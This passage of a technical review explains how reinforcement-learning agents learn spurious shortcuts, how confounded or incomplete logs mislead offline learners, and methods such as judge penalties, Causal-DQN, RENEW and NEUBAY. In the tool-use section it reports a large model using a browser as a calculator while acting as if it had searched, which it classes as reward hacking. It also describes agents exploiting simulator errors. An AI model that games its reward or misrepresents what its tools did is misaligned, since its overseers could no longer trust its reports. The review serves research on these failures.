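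The second agent held its score because the designers had specified which inputs were real. The test therefore measures how much a broken cue can lower an agent's score, but it does not offer a way to find such a cue. Removing the extra inputs also lowered the training score on the heavy pole by 144 points. The four real inputs describe the cart and pole completely, so the agent presumably had enough information but failed to learn well from it.

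### A tag on factual questions

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a cue in the training of a language-model agent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, where searching helps, and 500 mathematical questions from the DeepMath dataset, where running code can help. While answering, the model could call a web search or a Python interpreter and continue with the result.

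In each run, the researchers attached one tag to every question of one type and to none of the other type. The tag gave no information about whether a question needed a tool. Three tags suggested searching: a source line with the label WEB_INDEX_742, the word REFERENCE, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look things up. Three others suggested code: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the word CODE.

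The model attempted each question eight times and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm made attempts more likely if they scored above the average for that question. Training lasted 30 steps of 64 questions, or about two passes through the data.

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on questions that did not need the tool, presenting each question once with the tag and once without. Only the tag differed, so a difference in the rate of tool calls measures its effect. The results below are for agents trained with a search-like tag on the factual questions. GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems that were not in the training data.

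| Tag | Maths test | Searches with tag | Searches without | Difference in points | Accuracy with tag | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 | 48.8% | 57.4% |
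| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 | 81.6% | 93.4% |

The wording of the tags alone does not explain this. When the model had trained on the same questions without any tag, adding the web-index line changed its search rate by −0.3 points on DeepMath and +1.4 points on GSM8K.

Tags that suggested code, attached to the mathematical questions, had almost no comparable effect on Python use. On factual questions, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python calls by 0.3 points. The word CODE raised it by 0.7 points on Natural Questions and by 3.8 on 2Wiki, a second factual test set. The script line raised it by 5.2 and 4.6 points, but an agent trained without the line showed similar increases of 4.1 and 5.3, so the line apparently prompts the model to use Python a little more often whether or not it trained with the line.

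Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so differences of a few points mean little. The changes in search rate are harder to attribute to chance, because all three tags raised the rate on both test sets and most of the increases were large.

### When a tag takes hold

Yang and colleagues propose that such a shortcut forms only if the agent has learned to use the tool well and the meaning of the tag fits the tool. The first condition would explain why the code tags failed. During training, the agent learned to answer factual questions by searching, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose from about 45% to about 75%. It made no progress in mathematics, where its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

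The code tags might also have failed because they are weaker cues. To separate the two explanations, the researchers swapped the tags, putting the code tags on the factual questions and the search tags on the mathematical ones. The table gives the range of percentage-point changes in needless tool calls across three tags and two test sets.

| Kind of tag | On factual questions: change in searches | On mathematical questions: change in Python calls |
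|---|---|---|
| Suggests searching | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Suggests code | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The left column supports the condition about meaning. Both kinds of tag predicted equally well that a question was factual, but only tags that already suggested searching became strong triggers. A language model's associations from earlier training seem to act as a prior here, determining whether the model learns "search when the tag is there" or "search when the question is factual".

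The condition about skill has weaker support. In every run, the agent learned to use web search well but not Python, so the difference could come from the agent's skill or from something else about the two tools. A run in which the agent became better at mathematics by using Python would settle this. Skill may also not be quite the right condition. A tag can only become linked to an action while training is still strengthening that action, so an agent that used Python expertly from the start might not form the link either. Thirty training steps on one small model are far from enough to establish Yang and colleagues' broader suggestion that agents become more susceptible as they become more capable.

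### Why correct answers hide the fault

An evaluation that checks only final answers could easily miss this behaviour. Yang and colleagues write the probability of a correct answer to a question x as

P(correct | x) = Σ π(T | x) · P(correct | x, T),

where the sum runs over the tools T and π(T | x) is the probability that the agent chooses T. Suppose the agent is as likely to solve a problem after a pointless search as without one. The second factor is then the same in both cases, and the total doesn't depend on how often the agent searches. A reward for correct answers gives the agent no reason to search less.

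The web-index results come close to this case. On DeepMath, the tag raised the search rate from 2.7% to 22.6%, while accuracy fell from 54.0% to 53.4%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.0%. The agent could mostly ignore what it found and still solve the problem, but searching took extra time and computation.

With the answer-format tag, accuracy fell by 8.6 points on DeepMath and 11.8 on GSM8K, so checking final answers would have revealed a problem but not what it was. Part of the drop on DeepMath probably comes from the instruction itself, because the untrained model also did 3.6 points worse with it.

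Odd tool use has also appeared in a widely used model without a planted cue. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. They class this as a form of reward hacking.

### A penalty for unnecessary calls

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to score each tool call as well as the answer:

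total reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, classifies each call as necessary or unnecessary, based on whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. It receives the question, the type of tool and the agent's input to the tool. Calls for trivial arithmetic or double-checking count as unnecessary. A correct answer with one unnecessary call earns 0.5, and a correct answer with two earns no more than a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls.

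The penalty removed the effect. Agents trained with it on any of the three search tags searched on at most 0.3% of tagged mathematical questions, and their accuracy stayed high. On tagged GSM8K questions, the agent trained with the web-index tag scored 92.8% with the penalty and 83.0% without it.

However, Yang and colleagues report these results only for mathematical questions, where the right number of searches is close to zero, so an agent that had stopped searching for every question would look just as good. They say that the penalty preserves task performance, but they don't report the penalised agents' accuracy on the factual questions, which do need searches.

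Whether the agent keeps making useful searches depends on the judge. On the factual test questions without a tag, accuracy rose from 25.4% before training to 55.2% after training without tags or penalties. If searching accounts for the whole gain, a search on such a question raises expected reward by about 0.3. An agent that makes one search per question would then get more reward by not searching if the judge called more than 60% of useful searches unnecessary, because the expected penalty would exceed 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. For an agent that needs two searches, the limit is 30%. The judge could plausibly make such errors, since "a competent model" may have memorized facts that a small one has to look up. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased, but they do not report how often it is wrong.

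The dataset also limits how far the results generalize. It has only 1,000 questions, and in the main experiments the tag identified the type of question perfectly. In a further experiment with the answer-format tag, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged questions that were factual. Needless searches on DeepMath increased by 21.7 points at 100%, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%, but by 0.0 at 70% and no more than 2.1 below that. GSM8K showed the same pattern. A cue in ordinary training data would therefore have to be quite reliable to cause such large increases, although the paper leaves open whether the threshold holds for other tags or longer training.

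### Is the shortcut a mistake?

The shortcuts worked well on the agents' training data, so learning them was not bad reasoning. As with the red handles and long springs, the data could not separate "go right" from "get the coin". jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the network favours "go right" because it is the simpler policy, and preferring the simpler of two rules that fit equally well is normal scientific practice. On the heavy pole, the agent with the planted inputs scored higher in training than the one without. The language model faced no penalty for searching, so a pointless search did not lower its reward.

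This objection is right about what the data support, but an agent that considers two equally well-fitting rules should remain uncertain between them unless its prior favored one, and it can act on that uncertainty. Armstrong and colleagues built such an agent. Without using any rewards, their algorithm compared the training levels with images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. In another version, a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the right one. After further training in levels with moved coins, with the chosen goal as its reward, this agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. One choice was enough because only two candidates remained. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it produced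 the right two candidates.

The language model also had more information than its 1,000 training questions gave it. It already behaved correctly before this training, searching on only 0.2% of DeepMath questions with the web-index tag, and reinforcement learning made its behavior worse.

As with the levers, ruling out a shortcut requires cases in which the cue and the real cause call for different actions, and those actions must earn different rewards. A level with a moved coin meets both requirements, because running past the coin earns nothing. A tagged mathematical question meets only the first, because a reward for correct answers is nearly the same whether or not the agent searches. The agent therefore still made many needless searches when 80% of the tagged questions were factual and 20% were mathematical. For the same reason, replaying the questions with the highest regret would probably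 not have helped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method assumes a correct reward in the informative levels.

A flat penalty on every search could also supply the missing difference in reward, without a judge. Suppose each search lowers the reward by 0.05, whether or not it is necessary. A search on a factual question would still be worthwhile if it adds about 0.3, while an unnecessary one on a tagged mathematical question would lose 0.05. Yang and colleagues mention other research that penalises excessive tool calls to save costs. A flat penalty avoids the judge's errors, but it discourages tag-driven searches only if tagged mathematical questions occur in training, and a designer who does not suspect the tag has no reason to add them.

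## Learning from another agent's log: hidden causes and untried actions

The agents misled by planted cues could at least try actions during training and see the results. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's actions, observations and rewards, and it cannot collect more data before it starts to act. Engineers use this method where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as it often is in robotics.

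Another agent's log can mislead a learning agent in two ways. The other agent may have acted on information missing from the log, so an action can look good merely because of when that agent took it. The log also has no data about actions the other agent never took, so the learner has to guess their effects.

### A hidden state behind the choices

For example, a machine might have two arms and a hidden state, which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A player who can see the state pulls the arms. The log records each pull and its payout but not the state.

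| | State 1 | State 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the player takes arm 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that arm 1 pays | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Chance that arm 0 pays | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Arm 0 is better by 0.2 in both states. But the player mostly takes arm 1 in state 1, when both arms pay well. Nine in ten logged pulls of arm 1 come from state 1, and nine in ten pulls of arm 0 come from state 0, so the logged averages are

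arm 1: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

arm 0: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36.

A learner that cannot see the state meets each state half the time, whichever arm it pulls. Its averages would be

arm 1: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

arm 0: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The hidden state is a confounder, because it influences both the player's choice and the payout. In the general form that da Costa Cunha and colleagues give, the two averages for an action a differ only in how they weight the hidden state u:

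E[R | a] = Σ P(u | a) · E[R | a, u]

E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(u) · E[R | a, u].

The first is the average in the log, and the second is the average when someone sets the action without regard to u, as the learner will. A learner that trusts the log pulls arm 1 and earns 0.4 per pull, less than the player's 0.5.

More data makes this learner more confident in the wrong arm. If it starts by treating all payout rates as equally likely and assumes there is no confounder, then after 100 logged pulls in the proportions above, it assigns a probability of about 0.2% to arm 0 being better. After 1,000 pulls, that probability is far below one in a trillion. Its prior included the true averages of 0.4 and 0.6, but its likelihood is wrong, as it was with the faulty counter that recorded each payout twice. The learner treats every logged pull as if the player had chosen the arm at random.

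Adding some experiments to the logged data does not necessarily help. If the learner pulls each arm 100 times and pools the results with the 1,000 logged pulls, the typical averages are 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 0, so it still prefers arm 1. If it used only its own 200 pulls, it would almost always prefer arm 0.

Confounding can also make a good action look bad. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe doctors who choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient's condition is severe. Severe cases often end badly with any treatment, so aggressively treated patients can do worse in the records even if the treatment helps.

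If the log included the state, the learner could calculate the average payout in each state and weight the states correctly. Without the state, the learner can only work out a range for each arm's true average. Half the logged pulls used arm 0, and the log doesn't show what arm 1 would have paid on those pulls. Arm 1's true average could be as low as 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, if it would never have paid, or as high as 0.82, if it would always have paid. For arm 0, the range is 0.18 to 0.68. For any two arms that pay 0 or 1, the widths of these ranges add up to 1. Both ranges lie between 0 and 1, so they must overlap or at least touch. The learner therefore cannot prove from the log alone that one arm is better, however long the log is.

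### Confounded Pong

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim created this problem in the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles (*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A strong pretrained agent, the demonstrator, saw the whole screen. The learner received the demonstrator's actions and rewards, but a mask hid part of its screen, including the score and the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was in a corner and could not return it. Shots to the centre therefore looked more effective to the learner than they were.

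The researchers made similar versions of eleven other Atari games. They compared DQN with their own Causal-DQN after a million steps of training. Here are the average scores in five of the games.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, demonstrator's data | DQN, its own play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131 |
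| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 282 | 237 | 980 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so DQN lost almost every point and Causal-DQN won every one. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over the twelve games, and DQN with the demonstrator's data averaged 0.10. In Gopher, the player guards a garden from a burrowing animal. Causal-DQN could not see the tunnels, so it waited near the middle until the animal dug its way out. It outscored a demonstrator that tracked the animal while it was underground.

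Causal-DQN replaces the usual estimate of an action's value with a lower bound. If the demonstrator took action x in a recorded step, the agent updates its estimate for x in the ordinary way. For every action that the demonstrator did not take in that step, it assumes the lowest possible reward, followed by the worst possible next situation. Averaged over the data, the bound for action x in a visible situation s is

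P(x | s) · (logged value of x) + (1 − P(x | s)) · (worst possible value),

where P(x | s) is how often the demonstrator takes x in that situation. The agent then picks the action with the highest bound. This is the worst-case rule from the trap bandit, applied to all the environments that could have produced the data.

In the two-armed example, the lower bounds are 0.32 for arm 1 and 0.18 for arm 0, so the causal rule also picks the worse arm. Its guarantee still holds, because arm 1's true average reward is 0.4, which is above 0.32. But the rule favours actions that the player took often and with good results. This works well when the player is an expert, as in Pong, but not when the logged player chose the wrong arm half the time.

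It is therefore unclear from the scores how much of the gain comes from causal reasoning. Li and colleagues did not include a baseline that simply copies the demonstrator's most common action. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, which suggests that it did more than copy, but always taking an erratic player's most common action can also beat that player. They also did not include a DQN that learned from the same demonstrator with the full screen visible, which would have shown how much of the failure the mask caused. The masked games are hard even for a DQN that learns from its own play, which needed about three million steps before it began to improve.

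The method also assumes a finite set of actions and a known lowest reward. The convergence proof requires that the demonstrator sometimes takes every action in every visible situation. The theory assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, whereas the opponent's paddle in Pong moves gradually from frame to frame. In the experiments, the learner kept querying a live demonstrator instead of using a fixed log, and in the detailed version of the algorithm it also mixed in random actions, which are not confounded.

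With a second, mostly stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN reached only 0.55 of the demonstrator's level on the same scale. A bound on an action's value helps a learner little if it never sees the situations in which the action works. In Boxing, for example, this demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the mask hid, and Causal-DQN scored −16.9. When the researchers masked the left half instead, Causal-DQN matched the demonstrator's perfect score of 100.

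### How a policy finds its model's mistakes

Even when no causes are hidden, a log may contain few or no examples of an action. Many offline agents deal with this by learning a world model, a simulator that predicts what follows each action, and practising inside it. They can then practise actions that the log barely covers, but the simulator is least reliable for those actions.

Practice makes the problem worse because it selects actions with high predicted reward. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.75 on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate is picking the one the model overestimates most, and that overestimate tends to grow with the number of actions compared.

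Researchers call this model exploitation. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) give the example of an agent that trains in a faulty simulation of a maze and learns to walk through the walls. The policy earns an excellent score in the simulation but gets stuck in the real maze.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ in the real environment but worse in the model. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, such as all policies whose behaviour may change over time. The only exceptions are models that rank every pair of policies as the real environment does, and degenerate cases in which all policies have the same value.

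This result is weaker than the title suggests. It guarantees that the model reverses the order of some pair of policies, but the two may be almost equally good, or so poor that no sensible training would produce either. A model could be exploitable in this sense and still lead the agent to the best policy. The reward lost to an imperfect ranking depends on the model's errors and on how hard the agent searches.

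### Repairing the model

The usual defence is pessimism, which means lowering the simulated reward wherever several world models trained on the same log disagree, or keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this limits how far the agent can improve on its data. They propose correcting the world model by asking people which of two simulated events looks more realistic. Almost anyone can see that objects should not pass through walls, even though most people cannot demonstrate expert driving or surgery.

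People judging an agent's runs must be asked how realistic the runs are. Someone who instead judges how well the agent solves a maze may prefer a run that goes through a wall because it reaches the exit sooner, and that preference would reinforce the error.

For a comparison of single steps A and B, the world model implies that a person will prefer A with probability

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each outcome. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the agent stopping at a wall and 0.2 to it passing through. It then implies only a one-in-three chance that a person will find stopping more realistic. If the person chooses stopping, training makes that outcome more probable relative to the other.

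Each answer carries little information. Without a way to choose good questions, the method needed about a million answers to learn simple games as accurately as ordinary training did from 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW starts from a model that has already learned from a log, and most of its questions are about situations in which three versions of the model disagree. The table shows the percentage of steps in simulated mazes that the model predicted correctly after 1,600 answers.

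| Maze | Before repair | Questions chosen evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not include human mistakes, because a program with access to the true rules gave all the answers. They also measured the model's accuracy, not the success of an agent trained inside it. This matters because such an agent searches for the model's remaining errors. In a maze with 50 open cells and four possible moves in each, a model with 97.2% accuracy predicts five or six of the 200 moves wrongly, and the agent may need to exploit only one of them, such as a move through a wall.

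### The zookeeper's map

An agent can plan for uncertainty instead of removing or penalising it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo. Or it can follow a hand-drawn map, which always marks the right enclosure, but it has to learn to read the map first.

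In the training zoos, the robot eventually reads every map correctly, so following the map is the best strategy there and ordinary reinforcement learning settles on it. In new zoos, the robot will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% correctly, it would do better to peek.

The map contains all the information the robot needs about the zoo, but the robot doesn't fully know how to read it, and a limited set of training zoos cannot fully teach it how. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part is what the agent does not know about its environment. Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment from the agent's posterior, and the agent has to act without knowing which one was drawn.

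Peeking is the best plan only because the robot does not know which reading of the map is correct. In each zoo it considers possible, some reading leads straight to the otters, and following that reading would be better than peeking. An agent can therefore do badly if it works out the best policy for one plausible environment, or even for most of them, and then follows it everywhere.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward in the new environment if that environment is drawn from the agent's prior. The result therefore doesn't cover the agents with wrong priors in the earlier sections. If the robot's posterior implies that it can read 99% of new maps when it can actually read 80%, it will follow the map based on its Bayesian calculation and find the otters 15 percentage points less often than it would by peeking.

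The best policy in such a problem usually has to adapt. In another example, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and keeps guessing what it is, losing one point for each wrong guess. Suppose its posterior gives 0.6 to a shirt, 0.3 to a coat and 0.1 to a dress. An agent that guesses these in order, from most to least likely, makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average. DQN learned to give the same answer every time it saw a given picture. It was always right on pictures it had learned, but if its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended.

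Ghosh and colleagues approximated the posterior in larger problems by training four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy. They tested the combined policy on four computer games with 200 training levels each. It did better than PPO on new levels in three games and about as well in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO ended up worse than its untrained starting policy, but the combined policy did not. The researchers acknowledge that four policies approximate a posterior only crudely. These agents practised in real levels, but the theory applies equally to an agent that has only a log.

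### An arm that is missing from the log

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) compares pessimism and Bayesian averaging in a two-armed bandit. The log contains pulls of only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. After learning from the log, the agent plays for 100 pulls.

A fully pessimistic agent applies the worst-case rule to all the models that fit the log. In one of these models the untried arm never gives a reward, so the agent always pulls the known arm and earns 50 on average. A Bayesian agent, which averages over the models, can try the untried arm and then keep pulling whichever arm looks better.

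Suppose the agent initially considers every payout rate for the untried arm equally likely. Its plan is to pull that arm ten times and stay with it if it pays at least six times. The averages for this plan are as follows.

| True rate of the untried arm | Pessimistic agent | Agent that tries the arm ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
| All rates equally likely | 50 | 60 |

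Trying the arm loses 4 in the bad case and gains 40 in the good one. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern using a group of neural networks instead of an exact posterior. The networks mostly agreed about the known arm and disagreed roughly ten times as much about the untried one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent never tried that arm. An agent without the penalty earned slightly less than this pessimistic agent when the untried arm was worse and much more when it was better.

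The example favors the Bayesian agent because a bad pull loses so little reward. If the untried arm also had a 1% chance of giving −1000 on each pull, ten trial pulls would lose about 100 on average, and a one-in-ten chance that the arm is like this would cancel the expected gain. As with the brass lever, the agent also needs enough pulls left to benefit from what it learns.

The agent's prior also matters. An arm may be missing from the log because the previous player knew it was bad. For example, a doctor's records contain no cases of treatment with a known poison, and an agent that considers all survival rates for the poison equally likely has drawn the wrong conclusion from its absence. Such a log has both an untried action and a hidden cause, which is the player's reason for avoiding that action.

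### Bayesian averaging with simulated robots

For larger problems, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), an agent that does not penalise uncertainty. It trains 100 world models on the log to approximate a posterior. For each simulated run, it picks one model at random and keeps it until the run ends. The agent is not told which model it is in, but it remembers the whole run, so it can learn to recognise the model and adjust.

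NEUBAY was tested on 33 datasets, mostly from simulated robots that walk, run or handle objects. It had the best average score so far on seven of them, three by a statistically significant margin. The quality and variety of the data made a large difference to its scores.

| Data in the log | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
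| Medium quality, narrow variety | 15 | 3 |

The result for low-quality data matches the bandit example, where there is a lot to gain from actions the previous player did not take if that player was bad. Narrow data gives the models little evidence about anything outside the usual behaviour, and NEUBAY was often well behind on it. On the twelve walking and running datasets from the D4RL benchmark, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, close to the best pessimistic method's 83.6. In six mazes with a simulated ant, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also used a world model.

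### Why long simulations helped

Designers usually keep simulated runs short because each prediction starts from the last predicted position, so small errors accumulate. Ni and colleagues found that, without the penalty, short runs have a more serious problem than accumulated errors.

When a simulated run ends after H steps, the agent has to estimate the value of everything that would have followed. Its training target is

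(simulated rewards for H steps) + γ^H · (estimated value of the rest),

where γ is the discount per step. The estimate is likely to be too high, because the agent favours the actions that it overrates, and each new target then includes the old overestimate. Suppose the estimate is 50 too high and γ is 0.99. After 5 steps, about 48 of that error is still in the target. After 64 steps about 26 remains, and after 256 steps only about 4.

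To keep the simulation from drifting too far, NEUBAY ends a run when the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the log. It also normalises the signals inside each model, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Runs often lasted hundreds of steps. The table shows how the average score changed when the researchers altered one part of the method. For the hand and the ant, the table leaves out datasets with scores of zero.

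| Version | D4RL walking | NeoRL walking | Robot hand | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Runs end much sooner | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Moderate penalty | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Heavy penalty | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

In the second row, a run ended as soon as the disagreement exceeded the 90th percentile of its values in the logged steps. This brought the score close to zero on 16 datasets, and the agent greatly overestimated its own success.

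*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon within which a model of a given accuracy is not exploitable, under a relaxed definition of exploitation with a tolerance ε. This result is compatible with NEUBAY's long simulations, though it seems to favor short ones. The theorem compares policies by their value in the model, whereas NEUBAY combines a model with a separate estimate of later rewards and depends more on that estimate when the simulation is shorter. NEUBAY also stops a simulation when its models disagree, so its simulations are long only where the models have learned similar things from the log.

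The last row of the table complicates the Bayesian explanation. The agent needs memory to work out which world it is in, yet removing memory lowered the score by only about four points on the D4RL walking tasks and slightly raised it on the NeoRL ones. NEUBAY's success in those tasks seems to come mostly from accurate long simulations rather than from adapting to a new environment. In the ant mazes, however, the agent scored almost nothing without memory.

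### Where pessimism still does better

A penalty helped a lot on some datasets. It raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8 on a dataset from a simulated hopping robot, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a dataset of human demonstrations with a robot hand. Both logs had narrow coverage, so they probably contained too little information about unfamiliar actions for the models' average to be useful. But penalties did not help on every narrow dataset, and they made performance much worse in the ant mazes. The best penalty size also varied between datasets.

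A designer with only a log would have trouble finding that size. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each dataset by testing the finished agents in the real environment, and they reported the best results. This is common practice, and the methods they compared with had the same advantage, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But an agent tuned this way is no longer learning from a log alone, and its scores are probably higher than a designer without such tests would get. Ni and colleagues list better selection methods as future work and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

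A compromise is to average over models but give more weight to the ones that predict bad outcomes. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) does this with a method called PhyB. It takes the k models with the lowest predicted values for an action and weights each in proportion to exp(−q/λ), where q is the model's prediction and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose four models predict values of 4, 6, 8 and 10. With k = 3 and λ = 2, the weights on the lowest three are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the action is worth about 4.8, compared with 7 under a plain average and 4 under the worst-case rule.

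Lin and colleagues report the best results to date on several benchmarks, with the same settings throughout. The weights in what they call a posterior depend on how poor an outcome each model predicts for the agent, not on how well the model fits the log. PhyB is therefore closer to an adjustable form of pessimism than to Bayesian updating. In the bandit with the missing arm, any extra weight on low payout rates would lower the estimate for that arm below 0.5, and the agent would never try it.

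Disagreement between models also fails to reveal a hidden cause. If a designer trained 100 world models on a long log from the machine with the hidden state, nearly all would predict about 0.64 for arm 1 and 0.36 for arm 0. They would hardly disagree, so a penalty for disagreement would change nothing. Averaging their predictions would not help either. Nor would memory, because an agent that has practised only in worlds where arm 1 is better has never learned when to switch. It would pull arm 1 and receive 0.4 per pull instead of the expected 0.64.
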